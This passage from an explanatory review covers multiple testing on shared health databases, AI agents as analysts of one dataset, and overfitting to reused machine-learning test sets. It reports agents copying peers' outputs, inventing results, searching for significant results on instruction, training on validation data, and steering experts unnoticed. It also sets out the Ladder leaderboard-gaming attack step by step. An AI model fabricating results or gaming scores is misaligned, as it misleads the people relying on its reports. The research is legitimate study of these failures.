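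Alpha-spending penalises the team that collected the data, because even its first test has to meet a stricter threshold. It also gives that team a reason to keep others out, because every outsider's test uses up some of the budget. Alpha-investing requires a complete, dated record of everyone's results, which is impossible if people can download the data anonymously. The "yes" for alpha-investing on the incentive to share seems generous, since the first team again has to meet a threshold of 0.025, although a significant result replenishes the budget.

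The methods would give different results on the depression papers. Applied to the 28 results in order of publication, alpha-debt accepts the same 13 that survived Suchak and colleagues' correction. Alpha-investing accepts all 28, because every published result is significant and so adds to the budget. Thompson and colleagues had warned that publication bias would loosen its thresholds in this way. Under alpha-spending, the 28th team would need a p-value below about two in ten billion. A slower rate of spending would help, but only if every team kept to it.

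Thompson and colleagues also tried the methods on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. They ran 12,376 tests, checking whether the thickness of each of 68 brain regions was related to each of 182 measures of behaviour. When they corrected for all the tests at once, two findings remained. When they treated each behaviour as a separate paper and corrected only within it, 29 or 30 of the 182 papers had a positive result, depending on the type of correction. With alpha-debt, an average of between two and three papers had a positive result.

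They considered most of the extra findings false positives. But if no real relationships existed, we would expect only about nine of the 182 papers to report one. Some of the extra findings may therefore be real, although many of the behavioural measures overlap, so false positives among them would tend to occur together.

### Who decides which tests belong together?

All of these methods need a count of earlier tests, but there is no natural way to decide which tests belong together. A test of vitamin D and depression could be grouped with all tests of vitamin D, all tests of depression or all tests ever run on NHANES. The reviewers also complained that the methods are unfair to latecomers. Someone with a good idea might have to meet a stricter standard only because a hundred careless tests had already used up the budget.

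Thompson and colleagues hold that a distinct question may start a new family of tests, even though a change of team does not. A researcher who comes to the dataset late with a new question can therefore argue for the ordinary significance threshold. Some cases remain hard to judge, and researchers have an interest in declaring their question new. Thompson and colleagues also suggested that data holders describe a dataset before releasing it, so that researchers can register their hypotheses before seeing any results.

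### Other databases, and what journals have done

The surge extends well beyond NHANES. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) counted papers on 36 health and biomedical databases and used the trend from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the counts for 2023 to 2025. In 2025, nine databases had counts above the forecast's 95% range. These nine had 23,005 papers that year, about 11,600 more than forecast and three times as many as in 2022. Papers on the US drug regulator's reports of side effects had increased 5.6-fold, compared with a median of 1.2-fold across all the databases.

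Titles had also become more uniform. Among papers using one CDC database of public health statistics, the proportion with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. But Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually, and note that some of the growth in papers may be legitimate, for example because UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, has released new data.

Controlled access is one possible remedy, but UK Biobank already has it and is still among the nine databases. Researchers must apply, pay a fee and state their aims, which UK Biobank publishes. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, audited 321 UK Biobank papers on topics popular with formulaic researchers. They found that 7% lacked a valid application number and 25% had drifted substantially from the published aims. UK Biobank may have approved some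 of these changes, but it does not disclose its approvals. Publishing aims makes it possible to detect drift, but does little to prevent it unless someone checks the papers.

Journals have responded more forcefully. In September 2025 the non-profit publisher PLOS announced stricter standards for research on public health databases. Its journals now automatically reject such studies unless the researchers add further work, such as experiments or new analyses that validate the results (Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025, *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets*). According to Ide and Nakayama (2026, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*), the publisher Frontiers has also stopped considering papers based solely on NHANES. Frontiers journals had published 29% of the repeated papers that Maupin and colleagues found.

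Nature reported in July 2025 that the Journal of Global Health instead requires authors to declare how many papers on open datasets they have published in the past three years, disclose any use of AI and explain how they rule out false positives. *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* (2026) points out that AI can produce such explanations too. A requirement for new evidence is harder to evade and addresses the shared data directly, but it may exclude careful researchers who cannot afford to collect their own data.

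NHANES itself offers an easy first check of some claims. Each survey recruits new people, so a team could choose its analysis using the 2007–2018 data and then run it once on the 2021–2023 survey, provided that both include the same measurements. A pattern that arose by chance in the earlier samples would be unlikely to recur. The check would not remove a bias present in every survey, such as the tendency of people who cannot afford good food to have both low vitamin D and depression. To test whether vitamin D itself affects depression, researchers would need a different design, such as a trial that randomly assigns people to a supplement or a placebo.

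## AI agents as analysts of one dataset

When human teams analyse the same dataset, their disagreements at least show readers that the answer depends on the method. AI agents can now do the same analyses in hours, alone or as assistants to human analysts. Several studies in 2026 tested whether agents disagree as people do, and whether analysts who work with the same agent still make separate choices.

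### The human baseline

In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses about a European futures market on the same trading records. The paper calls the spread of estimates across teams, which comes from analyst error, the nonstandard error. It was about as large as the ordinary standard error. If the two are equal and independent, a single team's estimate is about 1.4 times (√2) as uncertain as its standard error implies.

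The teams revised their work after written feedback from peers and again after reading the five highest-rated papers, and the spread shrank. It may have shrunk because the teams corrected mistakes, or because they adopted whatever methods the reviewers favoured or the top papers used.

### 150 agents and one fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, estimate that that project took 343 researchers and about 27 years of work. They ran a similar experiment with 150 AI agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. All the agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 with the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 with Opus 4.6.

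The agents received ten years of records (2015–2024) for SPY, a fund that tracks an index of large US companies. The records covered every trade and every change in the best quoted prices, about seven billion rows. Each agent estimated the yearly trend in six measures of market quality and wrote a report. Gao and Xiao ran the agents in isolated environments because agents in trial runs without them had found and copied one another's outputs.

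The experiment had three stages. The agents first worked alone, then revised their analyses after written reviews by AI, and finally revised them again after seeing the five top-rated reports. In the first stage, the amount of disagreement varied greatly between hypotheses:

| Quantity | Median trend (% per year) | Width of the middle half of estimates | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
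|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Trading volume | +5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |

Nearly all the agents agreed that the quoted spread, the gap between the best prices at which someone can buy and sell, had narrowed. Their findings on volume differed with the measure they used. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and the fund's price rose strongly over the decade, so dollar volume could rise while the number of shares traded fell.

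Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. The agents therefore agreed closely about the data but answered two different questions, as some of the red-card teams had. The median of +5.84 means little because it depends on how many agents chose each measure. Sixty of the 150 agents counted shares, and the median would have been negative if another sixteen had.

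The disagreement about efficiency came from a small difference in the code, which a reader who saw only the conclusions could easily miss. In an efficient market, one price movement should not predict the next, so many agents measured the correlation between successive movements. If that correlation goes from −0.05 to −0.10, it falls as a signed number but grows in absolute size. Agents that used absolute values found a typical trend of +1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

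### Agreement by imitation

The written reviews barely changed the spread of estimates on any of the six hypotheses. In response to the reviews, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but across all six hypotheses more estimates moved away from the median (36%) than towards it (28%).

The top-rated reports had a much stronger effect. Where agents converged on a measure, the range of the middle half of their estimates narrowed by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used correlations switched to the variance ratio, the measure in the top-rated reports. These agents may have been sensibly adopting a better method. The changes on volume are harder to defend, because a good argument for either measure would have moved agents in one direction. Instead, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

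Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents agreed on whom to copy, not on what was correct. All the agents saw the top-rated reports, so the experiment cannot show how many would have switched measures if they had only been asked to revise again. But the second stage also prompted many switches without bringing the estimates closer together, so the reports probably caused the convergence. Since the human teams also read the top-rated papers before one of their revisions, imitation may explain part of their convergence too.

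### Fewer methods and stable habits

All 150 agents estimated the trend by fitting a straight line with ordinary regression. None calculated the change from one period to the next, the relative-change approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have steered the agents towards a trend line. The agents also studied a different market from the human teams, so the comparison is loose.

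In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat the 164-team experiment, and they too found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. When researchers had coding agents test the immigration hypothesis repeatedly, however, OpenAI's Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams had, and Claude Code varied them considerably more.

The choice of method also differed between model families. To measure efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used correlations, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. Someone who ran only the 50 Opus agents would have seen them all use the same measure and might have thought it was the obvious choice.

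To check whether the results depended on one company's models, Gao and Xiao gave the first stage to 35 Codex agents. The Codex and Claude agents found the same fall in the quoted spread, about 6.2% a year. This is stronger evidence than agreement among Claude agents alone because it holds across different models, although it still concerns a single fund. For volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. The question was equally ambiguous for both groups, but someone who read only the Codex reports would have seen little sign of it.

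### How far can a prompt steer the result?

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) reduced this ambiguity by telling every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents analysed three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools make programmers slower, and a long-running US election survey. They used the survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their professed ideology.

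The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Bertran and colleagues also gave each agent one of five personas. They gave agents with the neutral persona only the task. They told a second group that the hypothesis was plausible and a third that it was implausible. They instructed a fourth group to look for specifications that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and openly encouraged the fifth to search for a significant result.

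A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. The check was needed because some agents in pilot runs had made up their results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings from their training data instead of analysing the data. An agent that recalls those findings will agree with the human teams without adding any evidence.

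Even among the runs that passed, estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive. Agents whose persona openly encouraged them to search declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference on its own, which fits the weak link between prior beliefs and results among the red-card teams.

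The auditor rejected 57% of the runs that had open encouragement to search and 23% of the neutral ones. These rejections narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, and rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 26% to 48% for the others. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor may also miss mistakes that it would make itself.

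An auditor that reads one run at a time can catch a search within that run, but not a person who runs a hundred agents and publishes only the ten that agree. Denton showed that a hundred honest economists can produce the same misleading literature as one economist who searches. With agents, one person's search can look like the work of a hundred people. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with their code and data. The prompts would reveal a leading instruction, but readers would also need to know how many runs the researcher made.

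### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

In many projects an agent works alongside a person who signs the report. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial. They were studying Anthropic's own product, and two of them work at the company while the third belongs to its fellowship programme.

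In one study, 50 practitioners of causal inference (methods for estimating what an intervention caused) each worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

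- Measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost.
- Compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level or by comparing their changes over time.
- Assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled.
- Weight farms by their production or count each farm equally.

For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour. The participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

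On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When participants had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier steps. The agent's four assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right for 61%. That analysis was exploratory and involved few people, so the 82% is less certain than the 86%.

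When the participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who didn't mention it may still have been aware of its influence, since someone who finds an argument convincing may give it as their reason without saying where they heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been persuaded or may just have gone along with the agent.

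Many participants probably had no opinion to give up. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The trial was limited to one task, an agent instructed to promote one side, and participants who knew the methods but not farming. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This is unlikely to explain a difference of 72 points, though it would be a serious concern if the effect were small.

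### How a common assistant creates shared error

The coin flips gave participants agents with different preferences, so the group still split on each decision. Outside the trial, preferences aren't assigned at random. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so people who use that model for the same analysis would usually hear arguments for the same options. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, relays the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus among teams and make reviews of AI safety less independent.

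A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that analysts face two equally defensible options, one of which raises the estimate by d and the other of which lowers it by d, and that the truth lies midway. Analysts who choose at random make errors with variance d², and their errors tend to cancel when someone averages their results. Now suppose that all of them use an agent that favours the same option, and that each follows it with probability f. Their average then shifts by (2f − 1)d, and the variance that remains between them is 4f(1 − f)d². The original variance splits into two parts:

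d² = (2f − 1)²d² + 4f(1 − f)d²

The first part is now shared error, and the second is still analyst error. With f = 0.86, about 52% of the variance becomes shared.

If d is 0.10 and there are 29 teams, the common agent reduces the standard deviation of their estimates from 0.10 to about 0.07, so they appear to agree more closely. But it also nearly quadruples the typical error of their average, from about 0.019 to about 0.073. An ordinary agent may argue less persistently than the one in the trial, but even if analysts followed the common preference only 70% of the time, the typical error would still be about 0.043.

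The model assumes that neither option is better and that the analysts make no other mistakes. In practice, an agent may favour the better option and can prevent errors. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Part of any increase in agreement would then be a real improvement. It is hard for a reader to tell how much, because fewer coding errors and a shared arbitrary preference both make teams' results more similar.

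Expertise may help with errors more than with arbitrary preferences. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to leave part of the test unfinished so that they could break the task into steps and check the agent's work. In the farming trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two findings are compatible because a careful expert can catch the agent's errors, but choosing one defensible option over another is not an error.

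How much this matters for published research depends on how many analysts use the same tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Only 20% regularly used coding agents (39% among economists), and of these users, 86% used Claude Code. That last share may be too high, because the survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude accounts. The paper warns that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. Because most respondents did not yet use agents regularly, the warning applies more to future research than to the existing literature.

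### Using agents to expose hidden choices

Agents can also test whether the choices a published paper leaves out affect its result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team in the red-card study and let them fill in the missing details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, which suggests that those details had mattered little. Scattered estimates would have shown that the published description did not determine the answer.

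Gao and Xiao concluded from their experiment that running more agents is a wasteful way to find alternatives, because most agents rediscover the same ones. They instead used the approach from their 324-paper reanalysis, in which one agent lists the possible choices in a study and others vet and run them. They applied it to ten studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 per study.

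The agents reproduced the main estimates of all ten studies, but support for the published conclusions varied widely. In two studies, no valid specification gave a significant result in the published direction. In another, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and 2% of those that used an alternative. Five of the ten papers included a claim of robustness that their own data did not support. The ten studies were not a random sample of the journal's papers, so these proportions may not apply to the rest. For each study, though, readers now know which decisions to debate, most of which the published text did not mention.

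Gao and Xiao point out that the method can test only the choices on the agents' list. In their experiment with the fund, no agent proposed the relative-change approach, which most human teams preferred. A multiverse designed by those agents could therefore have shown a result to be robust without trying that approach. Asking models from several companies for alternatives would help, as would asking a few people who know the field.

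Analysts also need to see alternative analyses before they settle on an answer. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 people in which some participants saw a single AI analysis with an extreme but defensible result, and others saw several analyses of the same question. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended with beliefs closer to the median of the possible analyses. Participants rarely suggested specific alternatives themselves. Showing nine analyses helped little more than showing three.

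Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's opinion first. Their results favour the first proposal, because participants who already had an opinion still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent argued against it. Either change would work only if the agent recognised that there was a decision to make. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took the alternatives in their study from a list that human experts had checked in advance.

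## Reused test sets in machine learning

A shared assistant can push many analysts' estimates in the same direction, and a shared test set could do the same to AI developers' scores. The standard textbook advice is to use a test set only once, because a model's score fairly estimates its performance on new examples only if the model does not depend on the test examples. But researchers have scored thousands of models on the same popular test sets and used the results to decide what to try next. This creates a risk of adaptive overfitting, in which developers' responses to earlier scores raise later scores more than they improve performance on new examples. It can happen even if nobody ever sees the test answers, because each score reveals a little about them.

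### Why theory predicted trouble

Suppose a developer picks k models before seeing any scores and tests them all on the same n examples. The chance that at least one score misses the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

To keep this chance below 5%, the test set needs at least

n = ln(40k) / (2ε²)

examples. For an error of one percentage point, that is about 53,000 examples for a thousand models and 88,000 for a million. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of k, so a large test set is enough to compare a huge number of models.

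The formula for models chosen in advance no longer applies if each model may depend on earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that, with k models and n test examples, exact scores can then be wrong by as much as √(k/n), so in the worst case the test set must grow in proportion to k. If the organiser adds suitable random noise to the scores, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to about √k, and no general method can do much better. Going from a thousand models to a million would take about 32 times as many examples with noise and a thousand times as many without it, compared with 1.7 times as many for models chosen in advance.

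### Raising a score with random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a score without any learning. In a competition with yes-or-no answers, it works as follows:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Suppose a test set has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a team submits lists of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. The kept lists are right about 50.6% of the time on average, by luck, and a majority vote among many of them magnifies that small advantage. After 1,000 submissions, about 500 lists remain and their vote scores about 61%, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

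Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack raised the public score well above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%. They imitated the scoring system of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, which rounded scores to five decimal places, far too finely to hide the differences the attack relies on.

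A field follows similar steps when its researchers try many small changes, keep those that raise the score and combine them in the next model, although ordinary researchers do not submit random answers.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission with the best score so far. If the submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the participant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again. The attack therefore yields little information, because each lucky list that sets a record raises the score the next one must beat.

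With the Ladder, the error in the best score is at most about (log k / n)^(1/3), so for a fixed error the test set again needs to grow only with the logarithm of k. This guarantee is possible because only the best score so far has to be accurate, and participants learn little about submissions that fail to beat it.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin with a statistical test. Under attack, its best score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, its ranking nearly matched Kaggle's.

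*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates, however, that the Ladder needs about a million test examples to guarantee an error of at most 0.01, and most competitions have fewer. It also points out that a participant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified attack that works even from one account. In its experiments, adding a little random noise to the scores mostly neutralised the majority vote.

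The Ladder may matter more as an explanation than as a tool. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) replaced the shared test sets of two famous benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet of photographs in a thousand. They collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same sources and following the original instructions as closely as they could. They then rescored models from about a decade of research on the new images.

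Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows the best model and a much older or simpler one for each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | Accuracy on new images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
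| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The better models tended to lose less, which suggests that adaptive overfitting did not cause the drops. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because developers had tuned them after the longest series of earlier scores. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models hardly changed, except where they were nearly tied. For example, the leading ImageNet model came third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth, 0.4 points behind it, came first.

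Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Like the creators of ImageNet, they had paid online workers to pick out the photographs that matched a category, and they recorded what share of workers selected each image. They then built three ImageNet test sets with different average selection rates. They checked the labels in all three by hand, yet the average accuracy of the models differed by 14 points:

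| Average selection rate | Change from original accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 |
| 85% | −3.2 |
| 93% | +2.1 |

The results above come from the first set, because its selection rate was closest to the 71% measured for the original images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even this match was biased. With only ten or so workers judging each image, some images can get a high selection rate by luck and seem easier to recognise than they are. After they measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, about 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

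Some of that remainder could still be adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot rule out a form of it that inflates every model's score by roughly the same amount.

### A right ranking with wrong scores

The formula for shared error and analyst error explains how the order could survive when the scores did not. Let θᵢ be the true accuracy of model i, s the error that the test set causes for every model, and aᵢ the error specific to that model. Its score is

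xᵢ = θᵢ + s + aᵢ

and the difference between two models' scores is

xᵢ − xⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (aᵢ − aⱼ)

If a test set is equally too easy for two models, both scores will be wrong, but the shared error cancels out when they are compared, so the ranking can still be right. Developers often want to know only which model is better. In the red-card project, shared error was dangerous because all the teams were estimating the same quantity and wanted to know its size.

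This protection is incomplete if a test set happens to suit one type of model, because that part of the error does not cancel. In a near-tie, even small model-specific errors can reverse the ranking. The protection also does not cover claims about the score itself, for example that a model recognises images better than people do or is accurate enough for use in a hospital.

### The Kaggle competitions

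Two image benchmarks might be exceptions, and a new test set always differs somewhat from the old one. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided both problems by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If participants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public ones.

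Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting to reused test sets, although one competition had more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the top entries, any overfitting was usually less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions were competitions with very small test sets or a split that was not properly random. One had 3,528 submissions for a test set of 500 reviews, 400 of them public. In another, all the test data were brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest about 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

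The result may not apply fully to published research. Kaggle participants know that the hidden scores decide the prize, so they have reason to distrust small gains on the public part of the test set. A researcher whose paper depends on a benchmark score has no such incentive. Popular benchmarks also stay in use for years, much longer than a typical competition.

### Why was there so little overfitting?

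Theorists have proposed several explanations besides the idea that researchers follow the Ladder without knowing it. One is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. The average was 85%, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, an easy set of test images helps both of them. A thousand similar models therefore have far fewer than a thousand separate chances of a lucky score.

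Mania and colleagues calculated that ImageNet's 50,000 test images could safely rank about 257,000 models of typical accuracy, even if the similarity between models is ignored. (This uses a sharper bound than the formula above.) Accounting for that similarity raises the number about fourfold, but it also makes a result that holds on several models weaker evidence than it looks.

The number of possible answers also affects how much test scores reveal. A wrong guess on a yes-or-no question reveals the right answer, but a wrong guess on ImageNet rules out only one of a thousand categories. ImageNet scores therefore tell an attacker less about the correct answers than scores on a yes-or-no test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that Feldman and colleagues supported this explanation with proofs and experiments in 2019.

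Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a third explanation, that successful methods take few bits to describe. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final method can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If there are only M possible descriptions, the earlier formula applies with M in place of k, however many scores the researcher saw.

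### AI agents as researchers

Researchers can test this explanation with AI agents, because a new agent has no information about an earlier agent's search except what its prompt contains. Bertran and colleagues set eight machine-learning tasks, including image recognition and language modelling, for agents based on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent tried up to several hundred models and saw each one's score on a validation set, which served as the reused test set. Another agent compressed the explorer's method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third, the "reproducer", had to build a model using only that prompt and the training data.

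The reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. Without any description, they matched only its first attempt. In another experiment, explorers that learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far did at least as well as explorers that saw full scores. So the agents needed very little information from the validation set.

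The mathematical guarantee for the short prompts is much weaker than these results. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows so many 32-token prompts that, with 5,000 validation examples, the formula permits an error of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues point out that real prompts use a far smaller range of choices, but nobody has yet worked out how to count them properly. The guarantee for yes-or-no feedback is tighter, with margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation scores and scores on untouched data were at most 1.9 points.

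Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the method fail. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels, which reward memorisation. The explorers often trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of these 38 checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64.

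Reproduction from a short prompt is therefore a promising check for gross cheating. But training on the validation examples goes well beyond responding to scores, so the experiment does not show that the check would catch subtler adaptive overfitting. It also does not show what would happen if thousands of agents shared one test set for years. Neither the prompt limit nor the restricted feedback controls for contamination, in which an agent remembers validation examples from its original training.

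### What if everyone tunes on the test set?

Some developers openly or tacitly choose a model's settings by its test score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the harm. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight model designs for each. In every run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They compared the combination that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set.

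Choosing by test score always raised the average score, but usually not by much. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, around one point on a simple handwritten-digit task, and up to 2.8 points on a small language task. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When Fregonara and colleagues rescored the CIFAR-10 models on the new images from 2019, the gain disappeared, as expected if it came from luck with particular test images.

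The rankings barely changed when every design had its settings chosen on the test set. They were identical on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, with gaps of 0.30 and 0.14 points. But when only one design at a time had its settings chosen this way, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one other. Tuning every design on the test set mostly adds to the shared error, which cancels in the formula, whereas tuning only one adds to that design's own error and can therefore change its rank.

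Developers therefore need to say how they chose their settings, so that readers can compare scores from models tuned in the same way, although those scores are still too high. The experiment used a mild form of tuning, because the 30 combinations of settings were random and none depended on an earlier score. A developer who adjusts a model after each result could inflate its score more.

Tuning can also mislead developers who never use the final test set. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed large collections of tuning runs to check whether the search had abandoned better settings for ones that only looked better on the validation data. This had not happened in about 60% of runs, but in about 10% the final settings did worse on new data than the first or default ones. These figures exclude runs in which tuning had little to offer.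 A ranking that holds for clearly different designs may therefore fail for close variants of a single model, and many of developers' daily decisions are between such variants.

### Benchmarks with several criteria

The Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Tests of language models now often produce separate results for reasoning, translation, safety or cost, which users can weight as they like. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that producing results this way can remove much of the Ladder's protection.

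Take three models that developers submit in turn, with these error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task A | Task B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

On a leaderboard that counts both tasks equally, the third model does not set a record, so the Ladder reveals nothing new about it. Yet the third model is the best one for a user who cares only about task B. A leaderboard that serves every user has to reveal that, and competitors can use each such disclosure to guide their next submission.

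Allouah and Duchi's theorem gives the test set size needed to report the best score accurately under every weighting of the criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, this size still grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But it rises exponentially as criteria are added, until it reaches the square root of the number of models, as in the general worst case. The number of criteria needed to reach that point is only proportional to the logarithm of the number of models. Revealing an approximately best model without its score does not avoid the problem. Letting users rank models on one criterion at a time, instead of on arbitrary mixtures, helps much more.

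To test whether this could matter in practice, Allouah and Duchi ran attacks on saved results from four language model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of "routers", which send each question to one of two existing models at random, and used the feedback to build a final router by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. With single-score feedback they saw only average scores that set a new record, while with multi-criteria feedback they saw the task results of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks.

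They used held-back questions to measure two kinds of damage. The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best score on the held-back questions at any point during an attack. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones. The table gives the score gap that 90% of the 250 trials did not exceed.

| Benchmark | Score gap, several criteria (points) | Score gap, single score (points) | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
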